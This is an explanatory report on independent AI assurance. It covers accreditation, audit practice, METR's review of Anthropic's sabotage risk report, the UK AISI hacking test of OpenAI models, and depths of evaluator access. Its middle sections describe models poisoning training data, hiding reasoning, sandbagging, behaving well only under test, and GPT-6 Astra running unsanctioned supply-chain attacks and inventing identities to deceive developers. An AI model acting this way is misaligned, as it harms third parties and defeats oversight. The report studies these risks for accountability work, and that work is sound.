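| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms, with other lines of business | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| Organisations that adopt AI and assure it in-house | 33 | 6% |

Developers are the largest group of suppliers, and DSIT suggests that this may be because they can see how their own models work. A developer that assesses its own model is a first party. It could act as a third party by assessing another company's system, but the figures do not show how often that happens.

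Even the 266 specialised and diversified firms are not all third-party assessors. Many companies in the market sell advice, training or software that helps clients manage their own risks, none of which provides an independent conclusion. No published figure counts third parties separately, and the UK government says only that they make up "a relatively small portion" of the market. The count also leaves out non-profits, universities and research institutes because they do not provide commercial services.

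AI assurance appears to be a sideline for most diversified firms. The market employs about 12,570 people, and 96% of them work for specialised companies or developers. That leaves roughly 500 people across 215 diversified firms and in-house adopters, an average of between two and three each.

The 2025 roadmap attributes an estimate of "161 UK-based assurance firms" to DSIT's 2024 analysis, but that number does not appear in the analysis, and no combination of its four groups adds up to 161. The figure of 524 probably counts all firms operating in Britain, while 161 counts only those with their headquarters there. If so, the 161 would include the 84 specialised companies, which DSIT describes as UK-based. Neither document confirms this explanation, but 161 is certainly not a count of third parties.

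Forecasts for the market vary even more. DSIT projected £6.53 billion by 2035 if recent growth continued, even with many of the present barriers in place. A year later the government used a forecast of £18.8 billion, which assumed that barriers to adopting AI would fall. Growth on either scale would not show whether the assurance was good. World Privacy Forum research cited by DSIT found that 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used faulty metrics that could cause harm.

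### From a certificate to the accreditor

A formal system for checking assessors now exists, at least for management procedures. It works through a chain of international standards. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, might seek a certificate under these standards to show to customers.

1. The company sets up procedures that meet ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. These cover matters such as who is responsible for the tool, how staff assess its risks, and what they do when something goes wrong.
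2. A certification body audits the procedures. If they meet the standard, it issues a certificate.
3. The certification body has to meet standards of its own. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general rules on competence, consistency and impartiality for all certifiers of management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI.
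4. A national accreditation body checks that the certifier meets these rules. In Britain this is UKAS, whose assessors also watch certifiers' auditors at work, in what it calls witnessed assessments.

In September 2025 UKAS was running witnessed assessments in the UK, the United States, China and India. Seven certification bodies, including BSI's certification company and Schellman, were close to completing accreditation, and 12 more were applying. UKAS had also set up a committee of experts to decide what good certification of AI management systems looks like. It was therefore still working out how to judge applicants as it assessed them, which is normal in a new field but means that early accreditations rest on little experience.

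UKAS approval can give buyers good reason to believe that a certifier audits procedures competently, but approval under these standards does not cover tests of whether a model is biased or dangerous. Much of the work that matters most to people affected by AI therefore lacks equivalent checks on the assessors.

### Certifying people, processes or firms

The British government considered three ways of raising the quality of assessors: certifying or registering the people who do the work, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. Its roadmap did not cover certifying AI products themselves. The government chose to start with people, largely because it thought the market was too young for the other two options.

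Process certification would put a quality mark on a method, such as a firm's way of conducting a bias audit. Buyers would know better what they were getting, and British firms might find it easier to sell abroad. But the relevant standards are new and few firms use them. People could take a mark to mean that experts agree on the best method when they do not, and certification could discourage firms from improving a method afterwards. Assessors also combine methods differently for each client.

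The government also objected to the cost, pointing to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the expense. Small AI assessors would probably face similar difficulties.

Accrediting assurance firms would give buyers a recognised mark and a way to find competent assessors. But the firms' services vary so much that it is hard to write one set of requirements for all of them, and there are few standards to accredit them against. The government thought accredited certification of firms' management systems was the most practical form of this approach for the time being.

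The remaining option was to certify the people who do the assessments. BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain, had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals, and the UK Cyber Security Council offered a model. The council sets out the skills that cybersecurity professionals need and recognises different specialisms, so employers can tell who is qualified for which job. But the government considered it too early for a regulated profession. It wanted to agree on ethics and skills first, and suggested certifying auditing before other specialisms because auditing was relatively mature.

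Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors need to understand a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Those who audit governance need more leadership and strategic skill, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. The research also found that firms mostly trained auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use, and that newcomers had no clear route into the work.

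Starting with individual auditors makes sense while methods change quickly, because a competent auditor can learn a new test faster than a committee can rewrite a standard. But it leaves a large gap, since a well-qualified auditor may work for a firm that agrees to examine too little or lets the client suppress bad results. Professional rules can help the auditor object, but accrediting firms would address their conduct directly.

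### What Britain did in 2026

The government launched its AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after announcing it. BCS leads the group. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the other founding organisations are UKAS, BSI, NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute. The consortium also includes two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and the computer scientist Wendy Hall. The trade association techUK leads an industry advisory group.

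The consortium has an initial term of one year. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what it should produce in that time:

- a framework of skills and competencies;
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registration;
- requirements for the information that assessors need from clients;
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' rules;
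- a plan for building a recognised profession.

BCS says a professional register is a likely way for people to show that they follow the code. A code has little force if nobody can be struck off a register for breaking it. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK expects auditing to be the starting point for certification, as the government had suggested.

On 30 November, Buckley (2026) described delivery of the roadmap as "well underway" in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*. She works for techUK, which is helping to deliver it. The consortium was then about halfway through its year and still working on the profession, so its effect on audit quality was not yet known.

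The other main commitment was the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which was to support new ways of assessing highly capable AI. The government said the first round would open for applications in spring 2026. In January it announced a £10.5 million Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, which will develop testing methods and help companies validate assurance products. Horton (2026) called the centre "a central pillar" of the fund in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, and NPL called it "a cornerstone".

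DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), shows that the department awarded the work to NPL without competition, on the ground that only NPL could do it for technical reasons. The contract runs from April 2026 to March 2030. Its performance targets include at least three research outputs a year and at least three collaborative projects or industry events in total, which is modest for the money.

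If the £10.5 million comes out of the £11 million, one public laboratory will receive most of the money that independent firms hoped would go to grants, leaving only about £500,000 for everyone else. The announcements link the centre closely to the fund but leave it unclear whether the fund is paying for it. In July 2026 the OECD's entry on the *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still described the original plan for research, pilot projects and prototypes, and listed no awards. A national measurement centre may well be a better investment than many small grants, since assessors lack reliable methods.

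### An auditor of auditors

Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told fathomai that accreditation is the first piece of infrastructure he would build. "I feel bad for clients," he said, because they cannot tell which assessors can do the work. Large companies tend to call one of a few well-known names, which gives competent newcomers little chance to prove themselves.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil-society groups, published *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* in March 2026 as part of its series *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*. According to the report, users of an assessment need to be able to rely on the assessor's impartiality, competence and professionalism. Partnership on AI asks policymakers to prioritise a skills framework and professional standards, and to monitor the professional organisations that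 emerge. It asks funders to support independent assessors, especially non-profits and others working in the public interest.

Its most demanding proposals concern the bodies that would oversee assessors. They would regularly test members' competence and require continued training. They would also handle complaints, protect channels for whistleblowers, arrange for members to review one another's work, and discipline those who broke the rules. Once insurers offered suitable cover, assessors would also have to carry professional indemnity insurance, which pays clients harmed by negligent work.

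An organisation with these powers would be an "auditor of auditors". Financial auditing in the United States has had one since the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms, including samples of their completed audits, and can fine firms or bar them from the work. It can review a particular audit to check whether the evidence supported the conclusion. Accreditation is a weaker check on individual audits, because it mainly establishes that an organisation is capable of good work.

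To investigate complaints about AI audits, the board would need to see what the assessor saw. Partnership on AI therefore suggests that professional associations consider standard terms in their members' agreements that give overseers access to client information. Without such terms, confidentiality could prevent these investigations. Developers will probably resist because each additional person who sees their secrets increases the risk of a leak. A small team of inspectors working on the developer's premises would reduce that risk.

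Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, argues for a similar layer of oversight. He told fathomai that people will always suspect bias when companies pay for their own assessments, and that accreditors have to make sure "everyone is playing the game by the right rules". His firm already works in accredited markets, so new requirements might favour it over start-ups. That is a reason to keep the cost of entry low, but it does not weaken the case for inspecting audits. A register of auditors, which California's new law provides for, would be a useful start, but it would not show whether the auditors do good work.

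No body currently oversees AI assessors in this full sense. There is also little legal guidance on how to divide liability between the assessor, the developer and the deployer if a system passes an evaluation and then injures someone. fathomai argues that this uncertainty discourages firms from entering the market and leaves insurers with little basis for covering them.

### Should governments do the auditing?

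Some of these problems would disappear if government employees did the audits. A public institute does not need to please a client to win next year's contract. Its staff can hold security clearances and compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks, which few private firms could do. Developers may also be more willing to share secrets with a state body than with a company that works for their competitors. Partnership on AI recommends that governments support AI safety institutes in assessing frontier systems.

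Public bodies can build this expertise, as British intelligence agencies have done. Karner and colleagues conducted 15 interviews in government and industry between August and October 2025. They found that the national security agencies, which adopted AI early and had the necessary skills, did most of their assurance in-house and used outside tools only for specialised tasks. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, released one of its tools, Bailo, for others to use. Bailo stores models with their documentation and puts each record through a technical review and a policy review.

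Elsewhere in the defence and security sector, by contrast, several interviewees called outside assessors "critical" to the armed forces, which lacked the skills and resources to do everything themselves. The skills shortage is hard to fix on government salaries, because people who can test frontier models can earn far more at the companies that build them.

Scale is the strongest argument for private assessors. A national institute might examine a few dozen advanced models, but it could not examine every recruitment tool, medical assistant and insurance system in use. Private firms can specialise by industry, hire doctors or insurance adjusters, work across borders, and expand as demand grows. Brundage hopes that customers, insurers and investors will demand audits, in which case a market could develop before legislation requires them.

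Governments also have conflicts of interest. The British government wants to use AI in public services and hopes that AI will produce economic growth. When the Ministry of Defence tests a system it plans to buy, it is the customer and therefore a second party. Elections can also change an institute's priorities or budget. When a government tests foreign models, people abroad may suspect that it is helping domestic companies.

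Private provision has its own failings. British police forces told Karner and colleagues that they worried about becoming dependent on particular vendors, for assurance as well as for AI. Because their operations are sensitive, they cannot describe their needs to the whole market, so they keep returning to the same few vetted companies. Competition does little to maintain quality when buyers have so few options and cannot easily judge the work.

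One government interviewee proposed that, in defence, the government should set the criteria and passing thresholds, and outside contractors should assess systems against them. The government would then validate the results with its own tests or those of another third party. Private firms would do most of the work, but neither they nor their clients would control what counts as a pass. The government would need enough experts of its own to notice a poor assessment, though far fewer than if it did every assessment itself.

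The same arrangement would suit most ordinary AI products, with an oversight board inspecting a sample of audits. Governments have a stronger case for testing frontier models directly when the work requires classified information or a single mistake could cause a catastrophe. Outside evaluators are still useful in these cases because they can publish findings that a government would prefer to keep quiet.

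## How is an independent evaluation carried out, from contract to report?

Government institutes, non-profits and commercial firms all work through roughly the same stages. The assessor and the company agree on what the assessor will examine, then sign a contract. The company gives the assessor access, and the assessor gathers and analyses evidence. The company then gets a chance to correct mistakes, the assessor writes a report, and some or all of it becomes public. At each stage the company can affect what readers learn, even if nobody falsifies anything.

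### The stages of an engagement

The auditor of the hiring tool and its maker must first agree on the scope, meaning which version, jobs, months and kinds of unfairness to examine. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues propose covering four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and harms that emerge across society, such as addiction to AI. They also warn against "abstraction errors", in which an assessor draws a conclusion about the whole after examining only one part. For instance, the hiring tool might treat all ages alike in a laboratory test, but that test would not detect recruiters overruling it mainly when it recommends older applicants.

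Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as problems emerge. An auditor contracted to look only for ethnic bias, for example, would have to ignore strange results for disabled applicants. However, a fixed scope does protect the company from an open-ended inquiry.

The contract sets the timetable, the confidentiality rules and the assessor's right to publish. According to Brundage and colleagues, when frontier developers share non-public information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and final output of an evaluation. For example, if the maker of the hiring tool allows ten days and takes seven to supply the data, the auditor can run only the simplest checks.

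An auditor's access can include documents, data, staff and the system itself. To limit leaks, a company might let only a few members of the audit team read its most sensitive papers, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would then need a way to check its output.

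Assessors gather evidence from several sources so that they can check the sources against one another. They then compare the evidence with the criteria and decide how serious each problem is, since the overall conclusion may still hold even if the argument for one point is weak.

The company should then be able to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. Suppose the auditor finds that the tool passed 300 of 1,000 applicants from one district and 180 of 1,000 from another, a ratio of 0.6. The company shows that 100 of the rejected applications from the second district were duplicates. That district's pass rate is therefore 180 out of 900, or 20%, and the ratio rises to 0.67. The auditor should change the figure, but the tool still fails if the agreed minimum is 0.8. If the company asks the auditor to drop the finding because a repair is planned, the auditor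 should refuse, though the report can mention the repair.

Brundage and colleagues want reports to follow a standard structure that covers the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommendations. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full text, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Public readers would then have to trust whoever chose the redactions, unless the assessor can comment on them.

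### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

Anthropic wrote its sabotage report as practice for duties it might later take on under its own safety policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It deals mainly with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and considers nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or hiding weaknesses in code. Three claims support the conclusion: Opus 4 is unreliable at long, complex tasks, cannot reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

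METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. Customers were already using the models, so the review could inform people's trust in them but not the decision to release them. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly both on the argument and on the redactions. It gave a small METR team:

- the unredacted report, alongside the version with redactions;
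- a draft review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team;
- sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour;
- the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds.

METR could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel, and got permission to ask Apollo Research what it had seen when it tested an early version of Opus 4. Near the start, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. These included that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its performance on dangerous tasks, and that METR had received all the information researchers would consider essential. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and explain why.

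| Matter | What METR received | How far METR could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Redactions | Both versions of the report | Fully, by comparing them |
| Accuracy of the monitors that watch for bad behaviour | Evidence from Anthropic | It considered a test of its own but decided the data it had were unsuitable |
| Growth in computing power between models | Estimates and some of the method | It could not directly verify the estimates |
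| Answers to the checklist | Written answers | One interview with an employee, plus follow-up questions |
| Whistleblowing | Anthropic's statement that nobody had reported a relevant breach of policy | No independent check described |

METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to find out whether their accounts agreed. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview can reveal a careless answer that is widely known to be wrong inside the company, but it offers little protection against a deception that involves only a few people.

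METR learned more from its follow-up questions. Like many current models, Opus 4 writes out a passage of reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before it answers. If developers penalise suspicious-looking reasoning during training, a model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An assessor who had accepted the checklist answer would have repeated the mistake. But METR still relied on the candour of Anthropic's own staff, who carried out the investigation.

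### Where METR disagreed

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. It sorted its objections by severity and found none that were "critical", meaning serious enough to threaten the report's main conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original objections, though some in the published version were new.

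METR disagreed mainly with Anthropic's argument that a model with hidden motives would probably reveal them in its written reasoning, or chain of thought. METR replied that a model might follow bad goals almost by instinct, without ever writing them down, especially after training that discouraged it from doing so. METR also thought Anthropic was too confident in ruling out that Opus 4 had behaved well in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. The remaining significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data at the company. That difficulty probably depends on the precautions in place.

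Several of METR's minor objections were to weak arguments for conclusions it accepted. For example, Anthropic had cited how easily Opus 4 could be tricked with malicious instructions as evidence that it could not carry out complicated plans, but METR thought the model's gullibility had almost nothing to do with its competence.

METR discounted its own significant objections partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. That was reasonable in 2025, but it means METR's agreement does not apply to more capable models. If a later model could do days of complex work unaided, the same gaps in the argument would be much more worrying.

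METR found that Anthropic had marked each redaction in the public text and had good reasons for the redactions, such as keeping technical details from competitors. Only two affected METR's assessment: the estimates of computing power, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR asked Anthropic to summarise this material, and the public report now at least tells readers that METR saw it. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

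Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication, under the two organisations' non-disclosure agreement, and made no changes. METR understood that the review was meant to stop leaks, not to approve its conclusions. But that understanding was informal, and a similar one might not hold if a company disliked a review.

### The reviews that followed

METR has since made it easier to see what changes between a company's first draft and its last. In 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version dated 11 February, and a companion review covers a revised version Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR (2026) published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differ. Readers of the 2025 review learned how many objections disappeared during the process but could not read the earlier list.

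METR did the same in May for part of Anthropic's broader Risk Report of February 2026. In that part, Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models pose very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) recommended that people read its original review, which assesses the report as Anthropic first submitted it. This is good advice, because a company's unaided first attempt is better evidence of its own standard of analysis than a version revised in response to a reviewer's questions.

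The text METR reviews can still differ from the text the public reads. In both cases METR finished its updated review before Anthropic had updated the public report. METR (2026) expected the new public text to match what it had reviewed in content, though not word for word, and promised to review it again if any change materially affected its opinions.

METR's work now also covers incidents. In August 2026 OpenAI published its findings on an attack by its models on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) links to a separate METR report published the same day, so readers can compare the company's account of its own failure with an outsider's.

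### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

METR mostly judged an argument that Anthropic had written, while the UK AI Security Institute built a test and ran OpenAI's models on it. The test, Zero Energy, is a "cyber range", a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. It imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

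In earlier ranges, the institute had left a weak route for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover a way in that the designers did not know about. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6.2 Astra when the institute tested it, between 10 and 13 November 2026. The institute also tested two older OpenAI models. The models had no internet access and received no human help.

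| Model | Runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians are a better guide to what an attacker would spend than that figure, which newspapers liked. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute was struck that both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before.

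Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching for intruders, so the result does not show whether the models could avoid detection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They still had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The institute disclosed the error and plans, in the next version, to test models separately from outside the network and from a foothold inside it.

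The AI Security Institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. It warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public use. Testing without safeguards is the right way to measure what a model can do, because safeguards can fail and anyone who stole the weights could remove them. An employer or bank that wants to know what an ordinary customer could do with the public product needs a separate test with the safeguards on.

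Other conditions may have led the institute to underestimate the models. It calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a model that passes one test might also pass a harder one. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

### Does the result support OpenAI's "Critical" rating?

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability on its own scale, whose top level is "Critical". A model reaches that level if it can develop, without human help, working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

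Zero Energy provides fairly strong evidence on the strategy criterion. The models received only a broad goal, experts had hardened the network, and nobody had planted a route for them to find. It matches "from start to finish" least well, because the setup error spared the models part of the work of breaking in.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are unlikely to be luck. A model with a true success rate of 78% on this network would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so a much lower rate is hard to reconcile with the result. But all twelve runs used the same network, so they don't show how often the model would succeed against a different one.

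The test provides little evidence on the exploit criterion, which concerns real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more useful because the company, which tests AI models' hacking abilities, had the model look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium ones and 39% of Hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any Elite challenge. The improvement is large, but these results do not show that GPT-6 Astra meets the exploit criterion.

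A model needs to meet only one criterion to be rated Critical, so the UK test supports that rating well for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It does not support the Critical rating OpenAI gave at the time to GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, because the only Sol model tested was the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed.

A pre-release evaluation can leave little time to reconsider the release. Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra ended on 13 November, and OpenAI published the system card, its safety document for the model, on 17 November. According to Thesis9, OpenAI said it launched the model with tighter safeguards on risky cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The institute published its account of the test on 1 December, so customers who adopted the model in its first two weeks did so without it.

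### A framework for ordinary systems

Most organisations that use AI will never have METR or a government institute examine their systems. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a procedure for these ordinary cases at Carnegie Mellon University. It looks both at how people built and ran a system and at how well the system turned out. It has four components:

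- a responsibility matrix, which sets out who should do what at each stage of a system's life;
- an interview protocol with questions for each role;
- a maturity matrix, which describes good and bad practice at each stage;
- a template for the final report.

The assessor first finds the people who fill six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users, and members of the communities the system affects. The assessor interviews them and collects data, code, models and documents. The interviews cover everything from the original reason for using AI to monitoring after deployment. For each topic, the assessor then grades the process and the outcome separately as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading.

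Separate grades for process and outcome are useful because one can be good while the other is poor. The builders of the hiring tool might have consulted recruiters thoroughly and still produced a tool that does not fit the recruiters' work. Finally, the assessor gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest is for inadequate access, and the other three range from failure to meet baseline expectations to compliance with the best current practice. A separate grade for inadequate access is a good idea because it prevents a company that withholds evidence from passing by default.

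Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first was a tool for tagging business documents that a private firm had already retired. They interviewed four employees there and used what they learned to draft the maturity matrix and fill gaps in the interview questions. They then interviewed seven people at a public agency that was testing the second system, which allocated housing assistance. They also gave six outside experts a ten-minute presentation on the framework and then interviewed them.

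The pilots revealed problems that a test of model accuracy would have missed. An employee said the document tool came about because the business was eager to show it was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was technically feasible. In one pilot, the developers had not properly consulted the people whose daily work the system was meant to support, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". An end-user of the housing system wanted to know how it affected people later on but had no way to find out. Staff had also left both projects, taking knowledge with them, so the researchers recommend bringing in assessors early, if possible before anyone builds the system.

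The experts thought the framework was comprehensive and easy to learn, though one found it too general and another thought it less suited to general-purpose AI. Some warned that assessors might reach different judgements, and that mistakes could have severe consequences for a high-risk system. One expert, a lawyer at a car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. This is a serious problem because the procedure depends on companies volunteering.

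The evidence for the framework is still thin. Kim and colleagues did not collect data, model results or documentation in either pilot, so they tested the interviews but hardly any of the half of the framework that concerns outcomes. They interviewed nobody from the communities that the housing system affects, and an end-user doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions. The researchers applied the framework themselves, and nobody has compared it with an ordinary review or checked whether its recommendations improve a system. The professional services firm PwC helped fund the work, and a standard procedure for AI assurance could bring firms like it more business.

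Their definition of a third party is also loose. It covers anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a company's own internal auditors could qualify. An outside firm that used the framework repeatedly would be partly judging its own advice, because it would recommend improvements on one visit and grade them on the next.

### Who gets access, and what readers learn

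The METR review and the Zero Energy test are much deeper than most third-party assessments. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most such assessments of frontier AI relied on public information and public products. They regarded AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels, as the highest level reached in practice at the time.

Government institutes have had some of the earliest access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. *Updates on AISI's work* shows that the UK institute has since examined a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and begun testing the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally. Up to late October 2026, the entries that name particular models covered models from Anthropic, OpenAI and several Chinese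 developers, but none from Google, Meta or xAI. The institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and may test models without publishing the results, so the list is a better guide to whose results are published than to whose models are tested.

Evaluators given early access can still publish unflattering findings. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the AI Security Institute gave it cybersecurity tests in a simulated world to see whether it would attack targets outside the test. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, tampering with software that other people rely on and inventing identities to deceive developers. The institute published these findings under its own name in September, which makes them more informative than a favourable line in a company's document.

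Companies' own safety documents can be much vaguer about outside work. In its summary of GPT-6 Astra's safety, OpenAI cites "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" as one reason for its confidence that the model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. To judge how much the external testing adds, a reader would need to know who the testers were, how long they had, what access they received and which safeguards they broke.

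Even the fullest reports omit information readers would want. METR listed the assumptions it asked Anthropic to confirm but could not publish Anthropic's answers. METR also described its publication agreement, but few other assessors have made their terms public. When a well-known assessor is missing from a new model's safety document, readers usually cannot tell whether the developer never asked for an evaluation, the assessor refused the terms, or the two disagreed about what to publish.

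## How much confidence does each depth of access support?

An assessor can report only on what it could examine. Two teams can test the same model with equal care, but a team that can also read the training records may be able to draw much stronger conclusions than one that can only send the model questions. Readers of an audit therefore need to know what access the assessor had and what it could not have found with that access.

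### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

| Access | What the assessor sees | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Does the hiring tool score two identical applications differently when only the address changes? | Did a model fail a hacking test because it lacked the skill, or because it underperformed on purpose? |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as written reasoning | Did the model write that it suspected a test before it behaved well? | Does the written reasoning leave out something that influenced the answer? |
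| White-box | The whole model, including its weights | Could a thief retrain the model to remove its refusals? | Does the company run another model that it has not mentioned? |

Black-box testing suits AI well in some respects, because a tester can put thousands of questions to a system, and repeat them at will, without knowing how it works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least this much access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. The paper also says the results reflect how the system would behave in practice, which is too optimistic for models that can recognise a test.

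Black-box tests are much better at finding a fault than at ruling one out. Suppose a chatbot refuses all 1,000 of a tester's requests for help with a crime. A model that helped with 0.3% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 1,000 (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Over a million requests, that rate would produce 3,000 harmful answers. Attackers would succeed more often, since they can search for a wording that works and then reuse it.

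With grey-box access, assessors can explain some of these results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that chain-of-thought access let outside assessors identify cases of "sandbagging" (a model deliberately underperforming) that they might otherwise have missed. But this evidence depends on the quality of the written reasoning, and METR's objection to Anthropic's sabotage report was that a model might follow bad goals without writing them down.

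With white-box access, assessors can study the calculations inside a model, use them to design stronger attacks, and retrain a copy, but only if they have the infrastructure and expertise. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained copies to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organisations beyond the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to do so.

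### The argument that black-box access is not enough

The debate over depth goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which observed that recent audits of leading models had relied mainly on black-box access and argued that auditors could scrutinise a model far more closely if they could see inside it. The paper also called for "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how a company trained and deployed the model, including its code, data, documents and internal test results. With such records, the auditor of the hiring tool might discover that the maker had run five bias tests and published only the most flattering result.

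This is compatible with treating black-box access as a minimum, since a minimum may not be enough. Like NTIA, Casper and colleagues want readers to be told how an audit was done, including what access the auditors had.

Some companies have since opened up further. By November 2025, OpenAI had given outside testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and direct access to chains of thought. By default, it still offered models intended for the public or ready for release, and its contracts made the outputs of unreleased models confidential. At the end of that year, Brundage and colleagues described grey-box and white-box access across the industry as "highly limited".

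No settled vocabulary exists for comparing such arrangements. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes a scale of access levels for tests of dangerous abilities. It bases those levels on public information, so they may not match the access companies provide in private.

The debate has also shifted from how deeply outsiders can examine a finished model to how early they get access. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model in-house, long before release, and many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator,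 so it had an interest in this conclusion, but it is right that even complete access to a finished model cannot replace records of what earlier versions did.

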